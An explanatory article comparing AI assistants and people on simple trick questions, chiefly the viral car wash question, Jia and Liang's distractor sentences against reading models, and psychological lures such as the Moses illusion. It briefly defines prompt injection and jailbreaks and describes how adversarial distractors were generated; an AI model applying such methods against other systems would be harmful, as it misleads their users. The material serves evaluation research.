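# Simple adversarial prompts: how AI assistants trained on human feedback compare with human common sense

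## The question and the terms it needs

Simple adversarial prompts are questions, messages or web pages that push an AI system towards a wrong answer or action, even though a person needs no special knowledge to see through them. In a well-known example, a user who wants to wash their car says the car wash is 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The sensible answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model this question once, and 42 of the 53 recommended walking. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5 per cent chose driving.

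The short distance is the lure in this question, the part that suggests the wrong answer. The hidden constraint, an unstated fact that rules out that answer, is that the car has to be at the car wash. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) asked models questions with the same structure, including whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore when the boat needs repair, and whether to google the troubleshooting steps or phone the provider when the internet connection is down. Tang assumed, without formally measuring it, that people find such questions trivial. That assumption needs checking, because more than a quarter of the people in Wunderlich's sample chose to walk to the car wash.

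Such failures raise two questions. The first is how systematic they are, meaning how often, and across how many kinds of trick, models go wrong where people do not. The second is whether they reveal a robustness gap or a coverage gap. Models may have a robustness gap, in which irrelevant cues mislead them more easily than they mislead people, whatever the subject. Or the training may have included too few questions in which a very short trip requires a car, which would be a coverage gap. More examples would close a coverage gap, but a robustness gap would still cause failures on other tricks.

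### How an assistant is made

An AI assistant is a language model that developers have trained further to answer users and carry out tasks. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, mostly from the web. A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave two models the same opening words, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, which had only been pretrained, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

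Those later stages are called post-training. Developers first continue the next-word training on text that consists only of questions and good answers, so the model learns the format. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on this. People compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score any answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score only approximates what people want, and optimising it has side effects.

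By 2026 developers had added another stage to these, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as problems in mathematics and code. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2025), called it the de facto new major stage of 2025. Lambert therefore describes RLHF as one part of post-training and says it largely shapes style and hard-to-quantify preferences. DeepSeek R1, which popularised training on checkable answers, used about 5 per cent of its computing for post-training, and the leading laboratories have since devoted a growing share of theirs to reinforcement learning.

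"RLHF-trained" therefore describes only part of how a modern assistant is trained. The answer "walk" could come from pretraining, because short distances usually go with walking in written text. It could also come from preference training, if people liked brisk advice about fuel and exercise, or from training on checkable problems in which the text states every relevant fact. Testing only finished assistants cannot distinguish these sources, so a poor score is not by itself evidence against RLHF.

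### Three kinds of adversarial prompt

The word "adversarial" covers several activities, and a comparison with people makes sense for only some of them. Questions with a lure are the easiest to compare. Each prompt is a few sentences long and has a right answer, and a person can read the same words and choose from the same options as the assistant. Testing people this way gives a human baseline, which is their measured performance on the same items, with a stated sample, format and scoring rule.

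Other prompts steer the actions of an agent, which is an assistant that acts for the user, for instance by clicking through a shop's website. Some of these prompts also target people. A dark pattern, which is an interface designed to steer users into actions they did not intend, works on both people and agents, so researchers can give both the same errand on the same page and count the unintended purchases. Others, such as prompt injection, target the agent. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks on language models, defines prompt injection as planting instructions in outside material such as web content, files or the responses of a tool. People can be tested on a visible injection, such as a line asking the reader to send a password somewhere, because it resembles an ordinary scam, but there is no equivalent human test for text that only the software reads.

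Jailbreaks, finally, are requests that try to get around a refusal. The attacker is the user, who talks to the model directly and wants something the developer's rules forbid. A human baseline means little here, because a volunteer who writes the forbidden text may have understood the request and simply not have been given the rule. Researchers could give volunteers a rulebook, but the score would then measure how well people follow rules under pressure rather than their common sense. Many jailbreaks also depend on strings of characters found by automated search, which are not simple tricks in the ordinary sense.

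### The reading test of 2017

Researchers tried the same tricks on people and machines before AI assistants existed. The best-known early case in language is *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017). It belongs to the history of the subject because the systems it tested were small networks that only found answers in a paragraph. The usual test for such systems was SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where each answer is a passage copied from the paragraph. Scores use F1, which measures how much the words of the given answer overlap with those of the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

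Jia and Liang added one sentence to the end of each paragraph. A program wrote the sentence by swapping names and numbers in the question for similar ones and some words for their opposites, then combining the altered question with a made-up answer of the right type to form a statement. For example, a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution became "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers fixed the grammar and removed sentences that contradicted the true answer, so the correct answer to the original question stayed the same. From up to five remaining versions, the procedure selected the one that lowered the tested system's score the most.

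On 1,000 sampled questions, the average score of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and the human score fell from 92.6 to 79.5. Jia and Liang attribute much of the human drop to the scoring rule, which takes the worst result from up to five versions of a question and so gives people up to five chances to make an ordinary mistake. When they added a single randomly chosen sentence instead, people scored 89.2, a drop of 3.4 points. The sixteen models averaged about 46.6 on that easier version, a drop of roughly 29 points.

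When the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely failed, they had taken their answer from the added sentence in 96.6 per cent of cases. For people the figure was 27.3 per cent, so most human mistakes did not come from that sentence. The human figures somewhat overstate how well individuals do, because each one is a majority vote of three crowdworkers. A harsher attack, which appended ten words of gibberish chosen by repeated trials on the model, reduced the four models' average score to 6.7. It required too many trials to run on people, so it has no human baseline.

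### Robustness gap and coverage gap

The damage done by a cue is the score without it minus the score with it. Models show a robustness gap when irrelevant cues damage them more than they damage people, and when new kinds of trick keep working after developers have fixed the old ones. In the version of Jia and Liang's test with one random sentence, the damage was about 29 points for models and 3.4 for people. Without the second condition, a single blind spot would count as a general weakness.

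A coverage gap exists when a model fails on a kind of question because its training held too few examples of that kind. A model can have such a gap even when it knows the relevant facts. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the car wash question twenty times and got the wrong recommendation every time. When asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected itself in 95 per cent of those trials. The follow-up question points to the answer, as Jo concedes, but the corrections show that the model could use the fact that the car must be at the car wash once something brought it up. The training may have lacked practice with questions in which that fact matters and nobody mentions it.

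Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, drew a similar distinction between a weakness of the dataset and a weakness of the model, and proposed a way to tell which is present. They took a model that failed on a trick, trained it briefly on a few examples of the trick and tested it again. In one task, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and one trick was to append the empty phrase "and true is true". About 100 examples were enough for one model to recover more than 90 per cent of the performance it had lost, which suggests that the weakness was in the dataset. The extra training barely helped with misspelled words, even for a model that processed individual letters.

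A quick recovery may not mean that a model has learnt the skill being tested, though. Liu and colleagues found that three crude rules, based on phrases such as "more than", solved over 80 per cent of a numerical reasoning test. The models, which had also seemed to learn this skill from a handful of examples, had probably learnt the rules and no arithmetic.

Liu and colleagues remark that the two weaknesses can occur together, and so can the two gaps. A learner that needs separate examples of every trick would have both gaps. After training on enough variations of the car wash question, it answers that question correctly, but it fails the boat question until it has seen examples of that too. Each failure, taken alone, is a coverage gap that more data closes. The learner as a whole still has a robustness gap, because a person who has never heard any of these questions gets most of them right,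 while the learner will fail again on the next new trick.

In a real example from image recognition, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks on distorted pictures and compared them with people in a laboratory. A network beat the human observers on the exact distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on pictures with scattered black and white pixels did no better than chance, one in sixteen, on pictures with uniform noise, although the two distortions look much alike to people. The human observers coped with the distortions even though many were new to them. The experiment shows that the two gaps can occur together, but because it tested vision networks from 2018, it does not show whether they do in current assistants.

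A transfer test can separate the explanations by training a model on some kinds of trick and testing it on others. If the model also improves on the kinds left out of training, it has learnt something general about ignoring lures. If it improves only on the kinds it practised, the training has fixed only those weaknesses and the robustness gap remains. Success on a familiar trick can't distinguish between these possibilities. For example, Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* records a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, answering "drive" in a single run, and either a general improvement or exposure to a famous question would explain it.

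The same limit applies to *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026), a small project that trained a more recent reading model partly on Jia and Liang's distractors. The model's answers matched exactly on 89.9 per cent of the distractor questions, against 90.7 per cent of ordinary ones. The gap nearly closed for the trick used in training, but this is little evidence about other tricks. The training also used 10,570 ordinary questions, exactly the number in the SQuAD development set that served as the test, so the model may have seen some of the answers.

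Jia and Liang had already tested transfer on one of their models. Training on machine-made distractors raised its score under attack from 34.8 to 70.4. They then changed the attack slightly, using new fake answers and putting the extra sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end. On this version the retrained model scored 39.2, hardly above the 34.3 of a model without the extra training. It had apparently learnt to ignore the last sentence and reject a few stock fake answers.

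The result is stark, but the training was very narrow, using a single trick that always appeared in the same place. A model trained on twenty varied tricks might apply more of what it learned to a new one, and this result cannot rule that out. The test also requires knowing what the training contained. Outsiders can control this when they train an open model themselves, but they mostly cannot find it out for a commercial assistant.

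## The car wash question, asked of 53 models and 10,000 people

The question appeared on Mastodon, a social network, in February 2026. Jo recounts that a user called Kevin asked it of Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four said to walk. The post then reached Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where it drew 943 comments. Some commenters connected it with the frame problem, the old difficulty in artificial intelligence that a system has no principled way to know which unstated facts matter to an action.

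The question spread easily because anyone could try it in a few seconds and judge the answer without an expert. People who already disagreed about AI could also use it to support their views. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge* describes sceptics who took the failures as proof that AI is not very intelligent, and defenders who blamed the question for leaving too much out. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, says that engineers who see a new technology want to break it.

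### Ten runs for each model

Screenshots of single answers cannot show how often a model fails. The larger test came from Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models through one gateway. felix089 announced the results on Hacker News in *"Car Wash" test with 53 models* and called Opper "my startup". Wunderlich's article about the test ends by recommending the company's tools for adding context to prompts, so Opper benefits if readers conclude that models are unreliable without added context. Opper published every answer with the model's stated reason, so others can check the counts.

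Every model received the same question, without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message). It had to choose "walk" or "drive" and fill in a reasoning field. In the first run, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. The last column of the table gives the range of true success rates compatible with each score, as an exact 95 per cent binomial interval.

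| Correct runs out of 10 | Models | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 (Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Gemini models: 3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite) | 69–100% |
| 8 | 2 (GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning) | 44–97% |
| 7 | 1 (GPT-5) | 35–93% |
| 6 | 1 | 26–88% |
| 5 | 1 | 19–81% |
| 4 | 3 | 12–74% |
| 2 | 3 | 3–56% |
| 1 | 4 | 0–45% |
| 0 | 33 | 0–31% |

The share of correct answers hardly changed on repetition, from 21 per cent in the single run to 20 per cent (106 of 530) in the ten-run test, although Wunderlich writes that the results "got worse". The number of passing models fell from 11 to 5 because passing the ten-run test required ten correct answers instead of one.

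The scores count only whether a model chose "walk" or "drive", not the reasons it gave. Perplexity's Sonar was marked correct in the single run for choosing "drive", although it argued, irrelevantly, that driving 50 metres pollutes less because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. It made the same argument in the ten later runs and chose "walk" every time. Claude Opus 4.1 chose "walk" in all ten runs and got no credit, although Opper's *10x run results* show that in five of them it also stated that the user would need to drive the car to the wash anyway. It usually defended the walk as a first trip to pay or look around.

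Wunderlich also left every model at its provider's default settings. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, told IBM's writer that the models that fail are typically smaller or have "thinking" switched off, meaning they write little or no working before the answer. GPT-5.2 scored zero in Opper's test, but a commenter under felix089's post reported ten correct answers out of ten from GPT-5.2 with thinking enabled. felix089 replied to a similar objection that the tested models were reasoning models. But a model that can reason at length may not do so by default, so the zeros may reflect the default settings more than the best the models can do.

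### Who the 10,000 people were

Opper obtained its human baseline from Rapidata, a company that collects short judgements through mobile apps. VentureBeat's *Rapidata emerges to shorten AI model development cycles from months to days* names Candy Crush and Duolingo among the apps, whose users can answer a brief task instead of watching an advertisement. Rapidata says it reaches over 10 million users in more than 3,000 apps. Teikari (2026) explains in the company's own account, *Rapidata vs. Prolific*, that participants receive no money, that newcomers first answer questions with known answers, and that each person has a running accuracy score.

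With 10,000 answers, the sampling error on the 71.5 per cent figure is less than one percentage point either way. The more serious doubt is whether people read the question. A commenter under felix089's post objected that nothing filtered out people who press the first button and that nobody asked respondents for a reason. Another wondered what the same crowd would score on "what is 1 + 1". felix089 pointed to Rapidata's general vetting, but that does not show how many careless answers get through.

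Teikari's figures allow a rough estimate of how much random tapping could have lowered the baseline. Rapidata's crowd answered 300 easy questions, each asking which of two pictures matched a line of text, and 91.6 per cent of the individual answers were correct. On Prolific, which pays participants by the hour, the figure was 98.0 per cent. Someone who taps at random gets half of such questions right, so if random tapping caused all of the crowd's errors, about 17 per cent of its answers were random. If the same share tapped at random on the car wash question, the other 83 per cent chose "drive" about 76 per cent of the time, and excluding the random answers would raise the baseline by only four or five points. For random tapping to explain every "walk", 57 per cent of the crowd would have had to tap at random.

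This estimate could be too low, because the car wash question takes more English than matching pictures does and Rapidata's crowd is spread across the world. Haste may also cause more errors here, since a person who skims the question and registers only "50 meters" will tend to pick "walk" rather than tap at random. That is the same answer a person misled by the lure would give, and it resembles the models' mistake. Wunderlich does not report asking the same crowd about a car wash five kilometres away. Anyone who reads and understands that version should choose "drive", so its error rate would show how much of the 28.5 per cent has nothing to do with the short distance.

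### Comparing the models with the crowd

Wunderlich states that the crowd had a higher success rate than 48 of the 53 models. The correct number is 46 according to the ten-run scores, because seven models scored above the crowd's 71.5 per cent. Five of them were correct in all ten runs and two were correct in eight. The article names these seven in its next sentence.

Neither count allows for luck. A model that answers correctly with probability *p* gets ten independent runs right with probability *p*¹⁰, which is about 0.025 for *p* = 0.69. A 95 per cent interval allows at most a 2.5 per cent chance of error at its lower end, so the true rate of a model with a perfect record could be as low as 69 per cent, slightly below the crowd's 71.5. An interval that allows the whole 5 per cent at the lower end starts at 74 per cent, and one more correct run would have raised the 69 per cent bound to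 just above 71.5. But Wunderlich tested many models, which makes it more likely that some got perfect records by chance. If all 53 had been exactly as reliable as the crowd, about two of them would have scored ten out of ten.

The low scores are much firmer evidence. A model that was never right in ten runs has a true success rate of at most about 31 per cent, far below the crowd's. By the ranges in the table, 40 of the 53 models did worse than the crowd, and ten runs are too few to tell whether the other 13 did better or worse.

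Wunderlich also remarks that GPT-5, with seven correct answers, was about as reliable as the average human. But GPT-5's score measures how consistently one model answers, whereas the 71.5 per cent comes from people who each answered once. That figure could mean that most people waver, or that about seven in ten would always say "drive" and the rest never would. It is fairer to count each model once, by its usual answer. Nine of the 53 models usually chose "drive", one was evenly split, and 43 usually chose "walk". By this count, 17 per cent of models chose "drive", compared with 71.5 per cent of people. The 17 per cent depends heavily on which models Opper included, since several were old or small and many came from the same developers.

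### Whether the question is ambiguous

The question doesn't specify where the car is. If it is already at the car wash, perhaps because someone else dropped it off, walking is the right answer. One commenter under felix089's post noted that at many car washes the driver has to get out and pay at a desk anyway, and another remembered a car wash where customers walked over with their keys and an attendant fetched the car. Others found the question suspicious because someone who needs to take a car to the car wash has no reason to ask whether to walk. A listener may therefore assume that some unstated fact makes walking sensible, or that the asker is joking. Either way, the natural reply is to ask where the car is, which the forced choice did not allow.

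These readings are possible, but they require the listener to invent a circumstance, while answering "drive" requires only the ordinary assumption that the car is with its owner. The objection still matters for the comparison because some of the 28.5 per cent may have had such a circumstance in mind. Researchers could test this by stating that the car is at home, adding the option "it depends", and asking both people and models for their reasons. If ambiguity caused the errors, most of them should disappear once the car's location is clear.

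Jo ran part of that test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the prompt included the information that the user was at home and her 2022 Honda Civic was parked in the driveway, the model recommended driving in 6 of 20 trials, compared with none without it. Uncertainty about the car's location therefore explains at most a small part of this model's failures. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) shows Gemini and DeepSeek recommending walking even when the question put the car wash 50 metres "from my home", though that wording still doesn't say where the car is.

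A warning that the question contains a trick would address the other reading, that the asker must be sincere. One commenter under felix089's post added "(Hint: trick question)" and got "drive" from a version of Grok 4.1 that had scored zero in Opper's test, but still got "walk" from Claude Haiku. These are single attempts, but they suggest that some models can find the hidden constraint when warned of a catch. People might well improve too, so a fair comparison would have to give both the same hint.

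### How much the surrounding prompt matters

Jo's first study, the one with the follow-up question, mainly tested which instructions make a model answer correctly. It grew out of InterviewMate, Jo's software for coaching people through job interviews. The central instruction was STAR, an interview technique that asks for the Situation, Task, Action and Result in that order. A second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), put the same instruction inside InterviewMate's full system prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines. Both studies gave the distance to the car wash as 100 metres.

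| Instructions given with the question | Model | Trials recommending "drive" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 |
| Role of expert adviser | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 |
| Role and facts about the user and car | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and facts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 of 20 |
| Role, STAR, facts and further background | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 |
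| Role and STAR | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 of 100 |
| STAR inside the 60-line prompt, first user profile | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 |
| STAR inside the 60-line prompt, second user profile | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 20 |

STAR contains no information about cars. Jo attributes its effect to the Task step, which makes the model write down the goal before recommending anything. The Task line was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successful trials with the role and STAR, and about getting the person there in the three failures. The jump from 0 to 17 is far too large to be chance. Jo also credits the facts about the user with ten further percentage points and the extra background with five, but those gains are two answers and one answer out of 20 and could easily be luck.

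The same instruction failed inside the long prompt. Jo argues that other lines, such as "Lead with specifics", made the model state its conclusion before its reasoning could change it. In one manual test, the response opened with "Short answer: Walk", went through the STAR steps, identified that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving.

That example fits the explanation better than the main results do. If the model had usually reasoned correctly after committing to an answer, most of its responses should have mentioned the hidden constraint. With the first user profile none of the 20 did, and with the second only 7 did. The long prompt also cast the model as a job candidate and asked for answers of 30 to 60 words, and either could have suppressed the reasoning. Jo tested no prompts of intermediate length and did not remove the suspect lines one at a time, so the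 experiment shows that the long prompt made STAR ineffective but not which part was responsible. Jo also withdrew the first paper's suggestion that its results supported InterviewMate's prompt.

The two studies cover one question and two closely related models, but they show that a model's score on the car wash question depends on its prompt. Opper's test used a bare prompt, while most people use chat products, which add instructions and sometimes notes about the user. A commenter under felix089's post found that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the five models with a perfect record, recommended walking in the Claude app. It switched to "drive" after the commenter turned off the app's memory and removed the biographical details.

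### Newer models and a famous question

In *I Want to Wash My Car*, Opper later put the question to 35 models, many of them newer than those in the first test, and let them answer in their own words. Of these, 22 recommended walking and 12 driving. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash said to drive, while GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro said to walk. Grok 4 also said to walk, although it had been right ten times out of ten in the first test. The poll recorded only one answer per model, so it cannot show whether Grok 4's answer was due to chance or to the different format. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, an independent retest by the blogger chorrocks, also found that most models failed.

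These results do not fit Danilevsky's view that the question no longer works as a test because it is on Reddit and has "been learned". Some newer models may have learnt it, though, because developers trained them after many web pages had quoted the question and explained the answer.

A model with web search can look the answer up. In Opper's 35-model poll, Perplexity's Sonar Pro recommended driving, identified the question as the "car wash test" and cited web pages to explain its answer. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a poll that gave the distance as 50 yards, Sonar Pro recommended walking and again cited search results. Fifty yards is about 46 metres, so the change should make no difference to anyone who understands the question. Sonar Pro was right in only four of ten runs in the first test, and the same inconsistency may partly explain why its answers differed between the two polls.

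A wrong answer from a newer model is therefore more informative than a right one, because the model failed even though the solution was widely available. A right answer is more informative when the wording or the facts are new. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tests models this way by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and by comparing the car wash with a coffee shop, where a short distance is a good reason to walk.

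## Human common sense as a yardstick

More than a quarter of the Rapidata crowd chose to walk to the car wash. Psychologists have found stronger evidence that simple tricks sometimes fool people. Most people give wrong answers to some of the psychologists' questions, even though those questions need no special knowledge.

### Tricks that people miss

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know that Noah built the Ark. Psychologists call this failure to notice a wrong word the Moses illusion. Erickson and Mattson described it in *From Words to Meaning* (1981), and Büttner compiled the results of their experiments and those of the next twenty years in *Moses and the Ark* (2002). In the first experiment, participants saw four such questions on a computer screen for five seconds each and missed the error 52.3 per cent of the time.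 When participants instead judged whether statements in a booklet were true, they missed it 26.5 per cent of the time.

People miss the errors even when their task is to find them, which suggests that they don't always notice the slip and choose to answer the question the speaker meant to ask. Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans (1997) asked participants to decide whether each question was accurately phrased. Participants missed the error in 18.3 per cent of the distorted questions when the instructions stressed accuracy, and in 32.9 per cent when the instructions balanced accuracy against speed. Refreshing people's memory hardly helps. In two experiments by Reder and Kusbit (1991), participants who had studied the relevant facts beforehand missed 31 per cent of the errors, compared with 35 per cent without that preparation.

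Barton and Sanford (1993) found the same effect with a question closer to the car wash one. They described a crash with survivors and asked where the survivors should be buried. The hidden constraint is that survivors are alive. Between 26 and 46 per cent of participants noticed the problem when the story was about a plane crash, depending on the wording, compared with between 73 and 93 per cent when it was about a bicycle crash. The logic is the same in both stories, but a plane crash brings deaths and burials to mind, which probably makes the lure stronger.

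People who fall for the Moses illusion may still sense that something is wrong. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) found in three experiments that participants were less confident when they answered incorrectly, even when they had little chance to deliberate. Scoring answers only as right or wrong does not measure this difference in confidence.

The Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005, consists of short problems that each suggest a particular wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. A later version relies less on arithmetic. One of its questions is how many cubic feet of dirt are in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. The tempting answer is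 27, but the right answer is zero because a hole has no dirt in it.

In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) gave that later version and a new four-question test to 473 adults in Britain and the United States.

| Questions | Correct | Lure | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later version, all four questions | 72.1% | 22.8% | 5.1% |
| Later version, estimate for people who had seen none of it | 60.3% | 33.3% | 6.4% |
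| Later version, the hole question alone | 33.8% | 47.6% | 18.7% |
| New test, all four questions | 36.1% | 41.1% | 22.8% |

The second row matters because between 41 and 75 per cent of participants had already seen each question of the later version. On the new test, people gave the lure 16.2 per cent of the time when they had seen the question before and 44.8 per cent of the time when they had not. Those who had seen the questions may also have been keener on puzzles, so exposure may not explain the whole difference. Still, a human baseline on a famous question has the same weakness as a model's score, because some people remember the answer. People also gave many wrong answers other than the lure on the new test, so its low scores partly reflect difficulty.

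Weatherhead and colleagues tested the models for a different purpose, to see whether they can stand in for survey respondents. They told each model to play a person with a given personality and a given level of reflection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every question on both tests correctly, whatever its persona's level of reflection. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the lure on 33.3 per cent of the questions in the later version, the same as the estimate for people, and on 25.5 per cent of those in the new test.

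Those lure answers look more like acting than mistakes. In a smaller set of runs, turning off Claude Sonnet 5's thinking cut its lure rate from 17.3 to 2.3 per cent. If the model were really falling for the lures, less reasoning should have raised the rate. Scores on the two tests also correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 in the models that gave lures, compared with 0.36 in people. The models seem to have applied one general level of carelessness to every question. Their lure rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an assistant would go wrong when answering as itself.

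### The same everyday questions for people and models

Psychologists write riddles like these to mislead, so the riddles may exaggerate how often people misjudge ordinary events. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested 142 people and 46 language models on short stories about everyday causes and effects. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The 433 items covered spilled drinks, moved boxes, and what is in front of a person, or to the north, after the person turns around. Half the question formats asked for the outcome and half for the cause, and all of them offered two options. Each person answered 55 items.

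People chose correctly 71 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.2 scored 87 per cent. Studdiford and Lupyan could read the internal scores for each answer in 42 models. The best of these, Gemma 4 31B, roughly matched people. Gemma 4 12B, whose pattern of answers was closest to the human one, scored 61 per cent.

Changing one word often led people and models to make the same mistakes. Both did well when the soup was on the stove and got warmer, but badly when it was on the table. People scored 92 per cent on stories in which an action changed an object's state, but 79 per cent on similar stories in which it did not. Nearly everyone saw that pushing a wagon from outside moves it, but most people and models also expected the wagon to move when Ali pushed from inside it. Across the 22 combinations of topic and format,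 human accuracy and Gemma 4 12B's preference for the right answer correlated at 0.89. DeepSeek-R1 tended to write longer reasoning on the items that people found harder.

As with Barton and Sanford's crash questions, people's answers here changed with content that makes no difference to the logic. A follow-up by Studdiford and Lupyan changed only the object in the story. When the object on the table was coffee, 79 per cent of people said that it would get colder after Ali turned on the stove, compared with fewer than 1 per cent when it was stew.

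The stew result is extreme enough to raise doubt about the scoring. People who guessed would have been right half the time, so nearly everyone must have read the story in a way that made "warmer" seem right. Readers generally expect a story to mention a stove for a reason, so they may have pictured the stew being heated on it, much as some people who answer "walk" may picture the car already at the car wash. Studdiford and Lupyan concede that the items are somewhat ambiguous but treat these answers as errors. An option such as "the stove makes no difference" would help show how many people misjudged the physics and how many filled in the story differently.

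Inattention is a weaker explanation. Studdiford and Lupyan excluded participants who failed more than one of five attention checks or took less than a second per answer on average. They then ran the test on a second group of 70 people (49 according to their methods section) and repeated questions that participants had got wrong. People tended to make the same mistakes again, and wrote justifications for them. Scores on the two occasions correlated at 0.60. Studdiford and Lupyan estimated that a first error made a second error on the same question 3.84 times as likely. That estimate also requires repeating questions answered correctly, but the paper describes repeating only the wrong ones, so the exact figure is hard to interpret. Random guessing would not produce repeated errors with justifications, but a stable misreading of the story would, so the retest doesn't settle the ambiguity.

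*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, by Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), found a similar overlap in formal logic. In a typical problem, the first premise is that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. The second is that Sally has a king. In earlier human data, 60 per cent of people concluded that Mary has an ace. This does not follow, because the half about John could be the true one and Sally could still have a king. Richardson and colleagues gave 383 problems with predicted human fallacies to 38 models released up to early 2025. Models that users rated more highly were no more accurate on these problems, but a larger share of their errors were the predicted human ones, with a modest correlation of 0.36.

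In Studdiford and Lupyan's test, the strongest models resembled people less because they avoided mistakes that people made. This is compatible with Richardson and colleagues' finding, which concerns only the kinds of wrong answers given. Neither finding suggests that people will easily answer every question that a model gets wrong. GPT-5.2 did better than people on the stories about soup and wagons, but at its default settings it recommended walking to the car wash in all ten of Opper's runs.

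### What the experiments inside the models can show

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday reasoning in both people and models relies heavily on pattern matching, meaning that the whole situation, including details that should not matter, cues the answer. Someone who instead used an abstract model of the world would apply the same rule whatever the objects were. They would know that turning around never changes what lies to the north, whether it is a painting or a city. People scored 58 per cent on such questions about nearby objects and 64 per cent on those about distant places, though the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly.

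To look for the cause, Studdiford and Lupyan examined attention heads, which are components of a language model that carry information from one part of a text to another. For each story, they wrote three variants that changed the relation and therefore the answer, for example by replacing "north of" with "south of", and three that changed only irrelevant content, for example by replacing a painting with a mountain. They then ran the model on the original story but replaced one head's activity with its activity on a variant. They classed the head as sensitive to content if the content variants shifted the model's preference between the two answers more than the relation variants did, and as sensitive to abstract structure if the relation variants shifted it more.

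Activity in the content-sensitive heads predicted human accuracy better than activity in the abstract heads. Studdiford and Lupyan also switched heads off by setting their output to zero. Without the content-sensitive heads, Gemma 4 12B's answers quickly stopped resembling people's. Switching off the abstract heads had less effect on the resemblance than switching off heads at random. The pattern held on average across the 15 models they tested this way.

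This is good evidence that the resemblance to people depends on heads that respond to content, but weaker evidence that pattern matching alone produces the answers. Content-sensitive heads tend to sit in earlier layers, where switching them off can disrupt all later processing, including abstract processing. The random heads used for comparison were drawn from all the remaining heads, with no stated matching by layer. Switching off content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more than switching off random ones, so these heads contribute to right answers as well as to human-like mistakes.

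The interventions were all on models, so the evidence about people consists of their answers, their repeated errors and their sensitivity to irrelevant content. A model that learns from human writing could reproduce the pattern of people's answers through a different process from the one people use. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can form abstract models of the world, and note that a person can step back and recognise such an error. They did not look inside the best-performing models, so the experiments do not show why those models did better than people.

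### Where irrelevant cues disrupt models more

Laboratory tests of distraction fit the definition of a robustness gap more closely, because they measure how much an irrelevant cue lowers accuracy. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 models with downloadable parameters and compared the results with published human data. One of the tasks was the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word and ignore its meaning. The text version replaced the ink with a colour label.

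When the word and the colour did not match, human accuracy fell from 97.6 to 92.5 per cent. The models' average accuracy fell from 92.6 to 55.5 per cent, a drop about seven times as large. On those trials, the models answered with the word itself 37.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.2 per cent for people.

Much of that difference came from small models. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the damage exceeded the human figure by only 4.3 percentage points, and the uncertainty range included zero. A small model may also have misunderstood the task. If it always answered with the word, it would score perfectly when word and colour agreed and fail when they did not, which would look like extreme distraction.

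Larger models did not do better on every task. In the 2-back task, the player sees a sequence of letters and reports whether the current one matches the letter two places earlier. Models wrongly reported a match for 32.8 per cent of ordinary non-matching letters, against 7.1 per cent for people, although the earlier letters stayed visible to the models. The nine largest models had an average error rate about 35 points higher than people's, and seven of the nine did worse than people. On a task that required withholding a response to certain colours, the same nine models made no false responses, while people made them 21.4 per cent of the time.

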